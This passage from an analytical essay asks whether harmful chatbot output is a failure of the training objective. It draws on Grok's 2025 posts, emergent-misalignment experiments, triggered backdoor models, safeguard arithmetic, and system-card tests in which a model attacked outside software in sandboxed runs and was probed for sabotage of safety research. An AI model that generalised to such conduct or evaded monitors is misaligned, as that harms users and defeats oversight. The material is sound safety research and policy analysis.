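Whether this saves the objective view depends on what "society's values" means. If it means whatever goal would have prevented the harmful output, the view cannot be false. Yuanbao's insults, Grok's posts and a fraudulent website written by a scammer's modified model would all show that the objective was wrong, but knowing this would not help anyone decide what to do about them. Gabriel's account allows this reading because it describes values only roughly, as facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that his definition is too vague to put into practice. It proposes treating values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that only serve some further aim, so researchers could at least ask people what their values are.

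A developer's rules, if published before the output, provide a firmer test because they make it possible to disprove the claim that the training objective caused a particular piece of abuse. The rules may have allowed the abuse, in which case whoever wrote them made the mistake and the training may have worked perfectly. Or training may have rewarded the model for following the rules, but the model broke them under an unusual prompt or a deliberate attack. The objective is at fault in an informative sense only if training rewarded answers that broke the rules, or failed to penalise them.

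According to xAI, the July posts violated values that Grok already had, so the instructions were at fault. Someone who blames the training objective could answer that a properly trained model would have kept to those values whatever the prompt told it about tone. One could test this by giving other chatbots the same three lines of instructions in the same threads. If they declined to praise Hitler, that would count strongly against Grok's training.

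The reply does rescue the objective view, but only by adding to the goal a rule against helping one person abuse another, which is the kind of content rule that the view's opponents were asking for. The two sides still disagree about whether training a model on such rules is enough. The evidence on safe completions suggests that this training helps a lot but isn't sufficient.

Narayanan and colleagues' scammer is a harder problem for the view. Someone who has downloaded an open model can retrain it, after which the original developer's goal is irrelevant. One can still say that the modified model has the wrong objective by society's standards, but only the scammer can correct it, and the scammer thinks the objective is fine.

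### Who may set the rules

Someone has to write the rules that protect third parties, and Gabriel's main worry is that some people will impose their values on others. He argues that even someone who had found the true morality couldn't expect to convince everybody else by evidence and reason. He therefore considers three ways to choose principles fairly despite disagreement.

One approach is to use principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. Prohibitions on harming people have wide support, so this approach is promising for cases like the classmate's. But such prohibitions rule out only some actions, and human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals. Gabriel is also cautious about the apparent agreement among published codes of AI ethics. In a survey of 84 documents, the largest share came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South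 and Central America were poorly represented.

Another approach is to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would rule out actions that benefit nobody. That rule wouldn't cover the cruel message, because the teenager enjoys it. But they would probably also want some protection against misuse, since any of them might turn out to be the classmate.

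The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting and discussion. Adding up preferences is dangerous for targets of abuse. If 1,000 people each gain 1 point from a joke and its victim loses 100, the joke still raises the total by 900. Gabriel notes that maximising a total ignores how benefits and burdens fall on different people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects aggregate preferences as the target. It treats preferences as evidence of people's values and favours principles for living together that the affected people could agree on.

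Companies have not waited for any of these procedures. Before the July episode, X users had complained that Grok was too "woke", and Musk asked his followers for "divisive facts" to train it on. Axios reported that their suggestions included Holocaust denial. After the Hillsborough posts, a British government spokesperson said the posts went against "British values and decency", while Musk wrote that "only truthful AI is safe". Grok's output included the argument that insulting Liverpool fans was not hate speech under UK law because the law doesn't protect football supporters as a group. Even if that is correct, a legal minimum is a poor substitute for society's values, and a false accusation about 97 deaths is hard to defend as truthful.

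Letting the developer decide can have an odd consequence. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said and answered accordingly. By one standard, the model was very well aligned with its developer, but xAI treated this behavior as a fault and told the model to rely on its own independent analysis.

Publishing the rules lets outsiders object to them. Reporters found the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had made its prompt public after the South Africa incident. But the instructions that xAI later blamed had reached the model another way. A published rule is useful as a standard only if someone can check that the model is running on it.

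Regulators can also force changes, but their rules apply only within their territory. Under pressure from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) blocked people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic content with the standalone Grok service, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Where the harm is local, restrictions by location can respect differences between societies, but they do less to protect a person in Britain if someone abroad can still have a chatbot write abuse about them.

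## Failures outside the training data and safeguards outside the model

Suppose a developer writes rules that nearly everyone accepts and trains a chatbot to follow them. The chatbot can still write abuse, because training checks its answers only on the prompts the developer used. Let $d(x)$ be the share of training prompts of kind $x$, and let $V_x(\pi)$ measure how well the model $\pi$ follows the rules on those prompts. Training tries to maximise

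$$J(\pi) = \sum_x d(x)\,V_x(\pi).$$

If prompts of some kind never come up in training, $d(x)$ is zero for them, and $J$ is the same whether the model follows the rules on all of them or breaks them every time. Its behaviour on those prompts depends on how the network generalises from other prompts. Usually it generalises well, and a model that has learned to refuse one racist joke will refuse most others, but a sound objective doesn't guarantee this.

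### Training on insecure code

Researchers reported a case of bad generalisation in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones. In the original experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with a program and the sample answer was code with a security hole and no warning about it.

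The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to people who had not mentioned code. It advised someone who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, praised Nazi ideology, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On eight open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50% after similar training. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

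They ran three controls:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so extra training on code is not enough to cause it.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not show it either if the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. The insecure code can't be the whole cause, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent it implies matters.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests.

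A developer who tested only whether the insecure-code model refused dangerous requests could therefore have missed the problem. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. This misbehavior would be even harder to find.

Fine-tuning a purely pretrained model on insecure code had a similar effect, so ordinary safety training is not the cause. That model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task. Misaligned answers were also more common when the questions asked for answers laid out like the training examples. Because the rate depends on the form of the question, a 20% rate on eight chosen questions gives little idea of how often such a model would cause harm in ordinary use.

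### Characters learned from web text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report OpenAI's investigation of what causes emergent misalignment. They produced it by training models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused it, even though a reward contains much less information than a sample answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training draws on something the model already has.

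To look for it, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features. Only a few features are active at once, and researchers can often match one to a recognisable kind of text. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, so the team picked out those whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then strengthened or weakened these features.

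One feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made 57% of answers misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many kinds of character from web text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also behave badly on other subjects. For example, suppose the odds that the model acts as a malicious character rather than a careful assistant start at one to a million. The assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and the malicious character 80%. Each insecure example is 16 times as likely to come from the malicious character, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds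 by 16. After five examples the odds are about even, since $16^5$ is about 1.05 million. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the odds would not have changed, which fits Betley and colleagues' control.

The calculation greatly exaggerates the speed, since GPT-4o was still giving mostly acceptable answers after 6,000 examples. A model could also reduce its loss by learning to write insecure code without any change of character. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that the broad change is more stable than the narrow one and gives a lower loss, which would explain why training tends to produce it.

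The insecure-code model's misalignment was surprisingly easy to repair. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it from 17.7% to 0.1% on OpenAI's stricter test, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour remained above its original level.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features responsible for the misalignment. These documents included descriptions of fictional villains, political blogs and first-person accounts of abuse.

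Training on these documents did not reliably reproduce the effect, even after the researchers reworked them into questions and answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4% in one model, with few incoherent answers. The rate in that model was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based on random documents. The effect therefore depends on both the subject of the documents and the form or wording of the training examples.

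This is suggestive evidence that the bad characters come from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues did not have the models' actual pretraining data, and did not test whether removing such documents would prevent the problem. Removing them would also mean losing people's accounts of being abused, along with the villains.

### Closeness to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. (They are not the Li and colleagues who trained models on 4chan posts.) They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the prompts in the bad training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training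 data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. But other results support them. Rewriting the same training content from advice into code, or the reverse, changed the rate of misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. When they instructed a model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, closeness to the training data no longer predicted how harmful its answers were.

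So fine-tuning on bad answers is not the same as telling a model to be evil. It could still strengthen a malicious character more on some prompts than on others, in which case both explanations would be partly right. Either way, a developer can use Li and colleagues' method to measure the distances before training and test the closest prompts first.

### What the two views can claim

Supporters of the objective view can point out that the researchers had rewarded bad answers in each of these cases. Control models trained on good answers stayed almost free of misalignment, and a small amount of good data undid most of the damage. OpenAI also found that an internal version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from the training for helpfulness, which would make it a fault in the objective.

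But developers can't easily find this kind of fault by reading the training data. The insecure code contained no hate speech, so a rule against hate speech would not have excluded it. Vetter and colleagues used advice whose creators had already removed the openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous, but training on the rest still caused misalignment in all four models.

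Supporters of separate treatment can therefore argue that developers have to test the finished model on subjects that the training data never mentioned. A single test may not be enough. A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on coding problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. Models trained on wrong answers in maths or science ranked CVs incorrectly about half to two thirds of the time, while those trained on bad health or car advice almost never did.

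Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a broader test for this reason. It has 3,202 questions and scores eight kinds of behaviour separately, including abusive content and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. An overall rate therefore can't show whether a model has become abusive, prejudiced or dishonest. The researchers also warn that known remedies reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, and that some hide it, so a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in certain contexts.

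The experiments show that the cause of harmful output can be hard to guess from its content. They don't by themselves explain ordinary insults or stereotypes. For example, there is no sign that Yuanbao's developers had trained it on sabotaged code.

### Shallow alignment

Safety training can also fail on the subjects it was meant to cover. Millière thinks it fails under attack because it is shallow. It strengthens a model's tendency to respond safely to particular kinds of prompt, but doesn't give it a general ability to recognise and settle conflicts between norms. He thinks many successful attacks exploit such conflicts by setting helpfulness or honesty against harmlessness.

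Con artists manipulate people in similar ways. Millière draws on moral psychology to argue that people usually resist manipulation better than models do, because they can override a first reaction by thinking about which norm matters more in the situation. He says models that reason before answering have not solved the problem and may have new weaknesses.

Emergent misalignment gives this account some support. One would not expect a few thousand coding answers to make a person with considered objections to Nazism start praising it. But it's unclear how a general ability to settle conflicts between norms differs from a very large and varied set of good tendencies. Mu and colleagues' written rules already settle some conflicts by specifying which requests to refuse and which to answer. Millière could reply that these rules help only with the kinds of request Mu and colleagues thought of. To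 test his claim, researchers could train one model on some conflicts between norms and another on the same number of plain refusals, then compare how well the two handle unfamiliar conflicts.

Millière calls current methods a "nonstarter" for preventing misuse. That is too harsh if preventing misuse includes stopping a teenager who wants a cruel message but gives up after one refusal. The judgment is more reasonable for determined attackers, who can keep trying until they find a prompt that training didn't cover.

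### How later training weakens refusals

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and even harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fine-tuning objective affects how much refusals weaken. They used six methods to train small open models on maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, then measured how often adversarial prompts got a harmful answer.

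The choice of method hardly mattered with little training, but with more training, models that imitated sample answers or were trained with DPO became easier to attack. ORPO and inoculation prompting did better. ORPO, which adds a preference between good and bad answers to imitation, kept the rate of successful attacks on a Llama model at 8.7%, but the model got only 60.0% of maths problems right. With inoculation prompting, the attack rate was 9.3% and the maths score was 73.5%. This method rewrites some training prompts to ask openly for an unwanted behaviour, in the hope that the model will then produce it only on request. This resembles the control in which users asked for insecure code.

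These results favour the objective view, because they suggest that a different objective can preserve safe behaviour through later training, but they are weaker than the paper's title implies. Averaged over all amounts of training, the success rates for the cybersecurity and legal tasks ranged only from 11.2% to 12.4% across the six methods, with margins of error of nearly two points. ORPO and DPO also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers that plain imitation did not use, so the methods differed in their data as well as their objectives.

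Open models are at particular risk because refusals can depend on a small part of the network, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) explain in *Addition by Subtraction*.

### Classifiers, monitoring and product rules

If a business fine-tunes a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers, a separate content classifier that checks the chatbot's answers does not change. Safeguards outside the model lose this advantage when someone downloads an open model, because that person can leave the classifier out.

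Developers use several kinds of outside safeguard, and each works with different information.

| Safeguard | Information it uses | What it can do | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | A prompt or an answer, sometimes with the conversation so far | Block the text or pass it to a reviewer | Harm that depends on facts outside the conversation |
| Usage monitoring | Records of many conversations over time | Identify accounts to review, limit or close | The first harmful answer, and abuse spread over many accounts |
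| Product rules | The user's age or location, and the features in use | Restrict who can use a feature and where its output can go | Harm within a permitted use |

For example, a message saying that everyone saw what happened on Friday could be friendly or cruel. The classmate who receives it knows which, but a classifier can't tell from the words alone. Usage monitoring might help if the same account had asked for 50 such messages about the same person, though the sender would already have 49 of them by then.

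Monitoring is also the only safeguard in the table that examines many answers together, so it could in principle detect that a chatbot nearly always makes doctors male. Someone would have to set it up to count doctors by gender, since a system that looks for abusive accounts would find nothing wrong with any of the users.

Product rules can limit damage without judging text. Grok's replies in July 2025 appeared in public as soon as it wrote them. If X had required a person to approve each reply first, the instructions that xAI blamed would have been just as bad, but fewer people would have seen the results. The location block on Grok in Britain is also a product rule, though it doesn't cover users elsewhere.

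### One correct flag in six

A content classifier can be very accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones, so about 84% of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
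| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 5,945 flags (16%) are correct. The classifier labels 99.5% of conversations correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 99.9% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a safeguard against rare harm.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of conversations that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged conversation is harmful is

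$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

This classifier's flags would be right 99.5% of the time on a test set where half the conversations are harmful, but 66% of the time on a service where 1% are. The developer would have to cut the share of harmless conversations flagged from 0.5% to about 0.095% for half the flags to be right in the original example.

Published agreement rates can mislead for the same reason. Researchers studying emergent misalignment use language models to label answers as aligned or misaligned, which is close to a classifier's job. Vetter and colleagues cite work by Afonin and colleagues in 2026, in which two people agreed with such a model on 91% and 93% of answers. That is good enough to compare a misalignment rate of 20% with one of zero. But if a classifier wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations, it would produce about 70,000 wrong flags in the example, and at most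 one flag in 70 would be right. (The agreement rates don't reveal how many of the disagreements were wrong flags, so this is only an illustration.)

How much wrong flags matter depends on what a flag triggers. If it makes the chatbot write a new answer, most users will hardly notice. Blocking the conversation stops 4,995 harmless conversations to prevent 950 harmful ones, which is worthwhile only if letting one harmful conversation through is at least 5.3 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Closing accounts automatically would be indefensible, since five in six closures would be wrong.

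A second check can remove most of the false flags. Suppose another classifier with the same error rates examines only the 5,945 flagged conversations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm about 903 of the harmful conversations and only 25 of the harmless ones, so 97% of the remaining flags would be right. It would also clear about 47 harmful conversations that the first classifier had caught. But if both classifiers learned from labels that treat a dialect as abusive, the second would confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

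### When layers fail together

Similar arithmetic supports using several layers of protection, which can work well together even if no single layer is excellent. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for abusive text, and its training makes it refuse 90% of them. Suppose also that a classifier checking its output would miss 5% of the abusive answers if the chatbot answered all 1,000. If the two layers fail independently, both fail on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of requests, so five get through. Monitoring that independently stopped half of those would leave two or three.

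But failures are often related. A request phrased as a joke, for instance, might fool the chatbot and also lead it to write something that the classifier mistakes for a joke. If $a$ and $b$ are the two layers' miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both fail is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2, 18 requests get through instead of five, and with a correlation of 0.5, 38 do. In the worst case, the classifier's 50 misses all fall among the 100 requests that the chatbot failed to refuse, so 50 get through. The classifier's overall miss rate is still 5%, but it misses half of the chatbot's harmful answers. Developers should therefore measure a classifier on the harmful answers that the chatbot actually gives, as well as on a general collection of harmful text.

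There are good reasons to expect related failures. A company may use the same written rules, labellers and pretrained model to build its chatbot, its reward model and its classifier. A mistake in the rules would then affect all three. Checks on training data and on output can also share a weakness. If both use classifiers built to detect openly harmful text, subtly bad medical advice could pass the first check and, when the trained chatbot repeats it, the second.

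Combining safeguards can still help. In Welbl and colleagues' toxicity tests, filtering both the training data and the output worked better than either filter alone, though the tests used a single scoring system for all the results.

Some evidence also bears on whether different language models make the same mistakes when they judge answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score answers for harmfulness, then compared its scores with human ratings and with those of two models from other companies. The average rank correlation was 0.60 in both comparisons. If the models shared many errors that people don't make, we would expect GPT-5.4 to agree more with the other models than with people. But the human ratings covered only 200 answers and could have contained many errors.

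Adding a different kind of information probably helps more than adding another classifier of the same kind. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. A developer who monitored the feature could have investigated before any harmful answer appeared. Domingues and colleagues take a simpler precaution in their benchmark, scoring every answer with two models from different families so that one family's bias has less effect. A button that lets the classmate report a cruel message adds information that neither the chatbot nor the classifier had.

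Extra layers also block more harmless conversations. If three layers each block 0.5% of harmless conversations independently, together they block about 1.5%, or 14,900 per million. The total would be lower if the layers often blocked the same harmless conversations, but such layers may well miss the same harmful ones too.

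## How researchers, developers and governments classify the problem

Suppose a developer finds, shortly before a release, that 95% of the doctors in its chatbot's stories are men. It could classify this as a problem of bias, alignment or style. The choice affects who tests for the problem, how much the company spends on it, and whether it has to delay the release.

How a developer classifies a risk can affect how much testing it gets. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity risk and High, one level lower, for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI searched automatically for prompts that would get past the safeguards in these areas. One measured part of that search used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an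 A100 chip, counting only the computing for Astra's own answers. Four outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Astra for hacking, dangerous biology, sabotage or deception. None of the results they contributed concerns how Astra treats different groups of people.

The label also affects how many harmless requests a developer is willing to refuse. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed only 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99%. Refusing about four more harmless requests in every hundred may be reasonable if it makes a biological weapon harder to build, but it would be hard to justify for preventing rude jokes. For harmful requests in general, OpenAI reports both safer answers and fewer unnecessary refusals.

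### Christiano's distinction and Casper's reply

In 2022 Paul Christiano, whose idea of intent alignment Kenton and colleagues had adopted, argued that people should keep alignment separate from what companies use it for. He counts offensive answers, made-up facts and help with breaking the law as misalignment if the developer didn't want them.

Making a chatbot inoffensive is only one use of alignment. If researchers learned to align models reliably, each developer could decide whether its systems write sexual content or comment on politics. Christiano has opinions about those choices but doesn't think it is his job as an alignment researcher to push for them. He does want to stop developers from releasing systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%. He also worried that people frustrated by overly restricted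 chatbots would turn against the research meant to prevent such a catastrophe.

Under his definition, similar posts can fall into different categories. By xAI's account, it did not want Grok to praise Hitler, so those posts were misaligned. Grok's earlier answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood is harder to classify, because xAI had just told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If the company was content with that answer, Grok was aligned and the company was at fault.

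The doctor stories are even harder to classify because the company may never have considered what share of fictional doctors should be men. If it didn't, it had no wishes on the question for the model to go against. One could ask what the company would have wanted if it had thought about it, but the answer would depend on the disputed choice between an even split and the share of men among real doctors.

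Casper describes his response as "a reply but not an objection". He accepts that people might confuse alignment with inoffensiveness, but denies that work on long-term safety is separate from work on present harms. He argues that present harms matter in themselves and that solving them would produce tools and laws that could be useful later. For example, a good recommender system has to work out what people truly want, which can differ from what they seem to want. (OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up.) Dealing with discriminatory AI would require laws that define harm and give people a remedy. The audits and paperwork required by those laws might later slow the release of a dangerous system.

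Casper also wants the two groups of researchers to be allies. He thinks it "overwhelmingly clear" that long-term safety researchers risk a bigger backlash by neglecting present harms than by making chatbots inoffensive. His evidence is mostly his own conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed, which is too little to justify that certainty. One reader argued instead that long-term researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from campaigners against bias, because the engineers building AI regard many of those campaigners as scolds.

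Christiano's prediction was about frustrated users, Casper's was about researchers who work on present harms, and his reader's was about engineers. Because these audiences differ, all three predictions could be right, in which case no label would please everyone.

Casper's claim about shared methods has better support. Sun and colleagues reduced stereotyped word pairings by editing a model's internal activity, and Wang and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment in a similar way. A newer alignment method could also be adapted to measure group disparities. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each complete that turn in a simulation. A monitoring model then flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, finding 34 by Astra and 73 by Sol. To measure a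 disparity, a researcher could instead keep the model fixed and change the user's name or dialect. A large sample matters in both cases, because a problem that occurs in about one task in a thousand would rarely appear in a small one.

A method that can test for both problems won't necessarily be funded for both, though. OpenAI built the simulation to look for misaligned actions, and someone would have to decide that looking for disparities was worth running another 54,218 tasks.

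### Where system cards put bias

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, assesses bias and integrity together with harmful requests and users' wellbeing. Anthropic had already put bias under "Safeguards and harmlessness" in its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. The company keeps these tests separate from its alignment assessment and from the tests required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks.

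Anthropic's system cards from earlier in 2026 describe the individual tests in more detail. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduced a new suite of election tests. The table compares the arrangement in these cards with the one OpenAI used for Astra.

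| Subject | Anthropic's cards | OpenAI's card for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | In the chapter on safeguards and harmlessness | In the chapter on model safety, with separate tests for users under 18 |
| Bias | In the same chapter as harmful requests | No test in the chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment |
| Alignment | Following Anthropic's constitution, resisting misuse, risky behaviour on the model's own initiative, sycophancy | Obeying restrictions, deceiving users, causing unintended harm at work |
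| Risks under the company's safety framework | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, high-stakes misalignment | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |

The boundaries are not very strict. Anthropic checks resistance to misuse as part of alignment, so a harmful request can appear in two chapters. OpenAI trains its models to respond well to signs of mental health problems as part of its alignment work, but reports the results under health. OpenAI's tests of harmful requests that combine text and images include a category for hate, on which Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, though the difference was not statistically significant. A model's refusal to write hate speech is weak evidence of how it treats different groups when the request isn't hateful.

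Someone who believes that insults and sabotage both come from a wrongly chosen objective could accept either arrangement. A developer may put two tests in different chapters because different teams run them, without taking a position on what causes the failures. But the arrangement affects what readers learn. Anthropic's cards at least include a bias result, while a reader who wants to know whether Astra stereotypes people won't find an answer in the chapters where they would expect it.

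Anthropic's bias tests also have gaps. The questions in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering are openly about groups, and GPT-4 did well on questions of that kind but still showed strong bias in the word lists. The two political tests measure a different kind of bias, since a model could treat left and right evenly and still make nearly every doctor a man. None of the three tests would find the skew in the doctor stories, so a developer could correctly classify that skew as bias and still miss it.

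OpenAI tests for some harms that no single message reveals. In one set of test conversations about self-harm and violence, each user message may look innocent, but together they suggest that somebody is in danger. Astra did better on these conversations than its predecessor. The tests show that a developer can check for a pattern if it thinks the pattern is dangerous enough, though detecting a stereotype requires comparing many conversations rather than reading one carefully.

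### Whether a poor bias result can stop a release

A poor bias result has no effect on a release under OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also addresses catastrophic risks.

When OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it tightened security even for its own staff and paused work that didn't comply with the new controls. It also introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which come before staff can use such a model widely. Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers would initially have access for advanced cybersecurity work. Alignment problems can therefore delay a model at OpenAI, but the company's alignment tests cover behavior such as getting around a security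 check and would not detect a stereotype.

A company can still delay a release for reasons outside its framework. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, which might well include severe bias. But the promise includes no threshold for bias, so whoever runs the test has to persuade colleagues that the result is bad enough to block a release.

Anthropic's recent releases suggest that this would be difficult when the problem is modest. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at responding to some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that some areas of child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site, and left fixes in training to future models. Fable 5.1 then did somewhat worse than its predecessor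 on single harmful requests, and Anthropic released it too.

These regressions may have been small, and changing the prompt may have been a sensible response. But they concerned suicide and children, which most people would consider more urgent than the gender of fictional doctors. If these results didn't delay a release, a slightly worse bias score probably wouldn't either. The prompt change also leaves a gap, because a business that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

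Supporters of separate treatment could respond by asking for a release threshold for bias. The developer would first need to choose a measure. A limit on the disparity $D$ in hiring recommendations would be fairly easy to write and check, but a limit on the share of fictional doctors who are male would require people to agree on the right share. Until they do, a developer has some excuse for leaving that test without a threshold.

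### Public lists that include both

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative AI Profile*, a voluntary guide for organisations, in July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is dangerous, violent or hateful content, which includes text that stereotypes people. Another is harmful bias or homogenisation, which includes systems that work less well for some groups or languages. An answer that calls an ethnic group lazy would belong mainly under the first, and the reward models' lower accuracy on African American Language under the second.

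NIST sorts problems by the harm they do, and none of its 12 risks is called misalignment or loss of control. A company can therefore use the profile without deciding whether a faulty objective caused the problem. The profile is voluntary, so it can't block a release.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, sorts risks partly by how they arise. Its first full edition, in January 2025, separates malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. It classes bias as a malfunction, alongside unreliability and loss of control. This grouping fits the view that harmful output is a failure of the training objective, since it treats both stereotyping and loss of control as AI doing something nobody intended. Misuse is in a different group, as supporters of separate treatment would want.

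The 2026 edition has no section on bias, though it mentions bias in other contexts, for example as a difficulty with filtering training data. The malfunctions it covers are reliability problems and loss of control, and it concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Leaving out stereotypes makes sense for that purpose, because they are not an emerging risk, but a government that used this edition as its list of things to test would miss them.

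### The UK and US narrow the subject

When the UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

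The institute therefore still covered harmful content when it was criminal, but it did not focus on stereotypes. Its tests of Astra reflect this. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it's unclear whether it would do the same in a real one. The institute also tested whether Astra sabotages AI safety research and how far it can control its written reasoning. None of these tests would show whether Astra convicts speakers of one dialect more often than another.

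In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay to remove its system. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order, including by asking suppliers for documents such as a model card and for a way to report bad output.

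The order uses "bias" mainly in the same political sense as Anthropic's even-handedness tests. Its examples of ideology include manipulating how a model's output represents race or sex. A penalty that moved fictional doctors towards an even split between men and women might count as that kind of manipulation. The original 95% probably would not, because the developer never intended it. The order could therefore class the correction as the bias, which is nearly the opposite of how Finkley and colleagues would see it. The order also opposes discrimination by race or sex, so it does not justify a hiring model that marks down women. But it targets judgments that developers add on purpose, and developers seem not to have noticed the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

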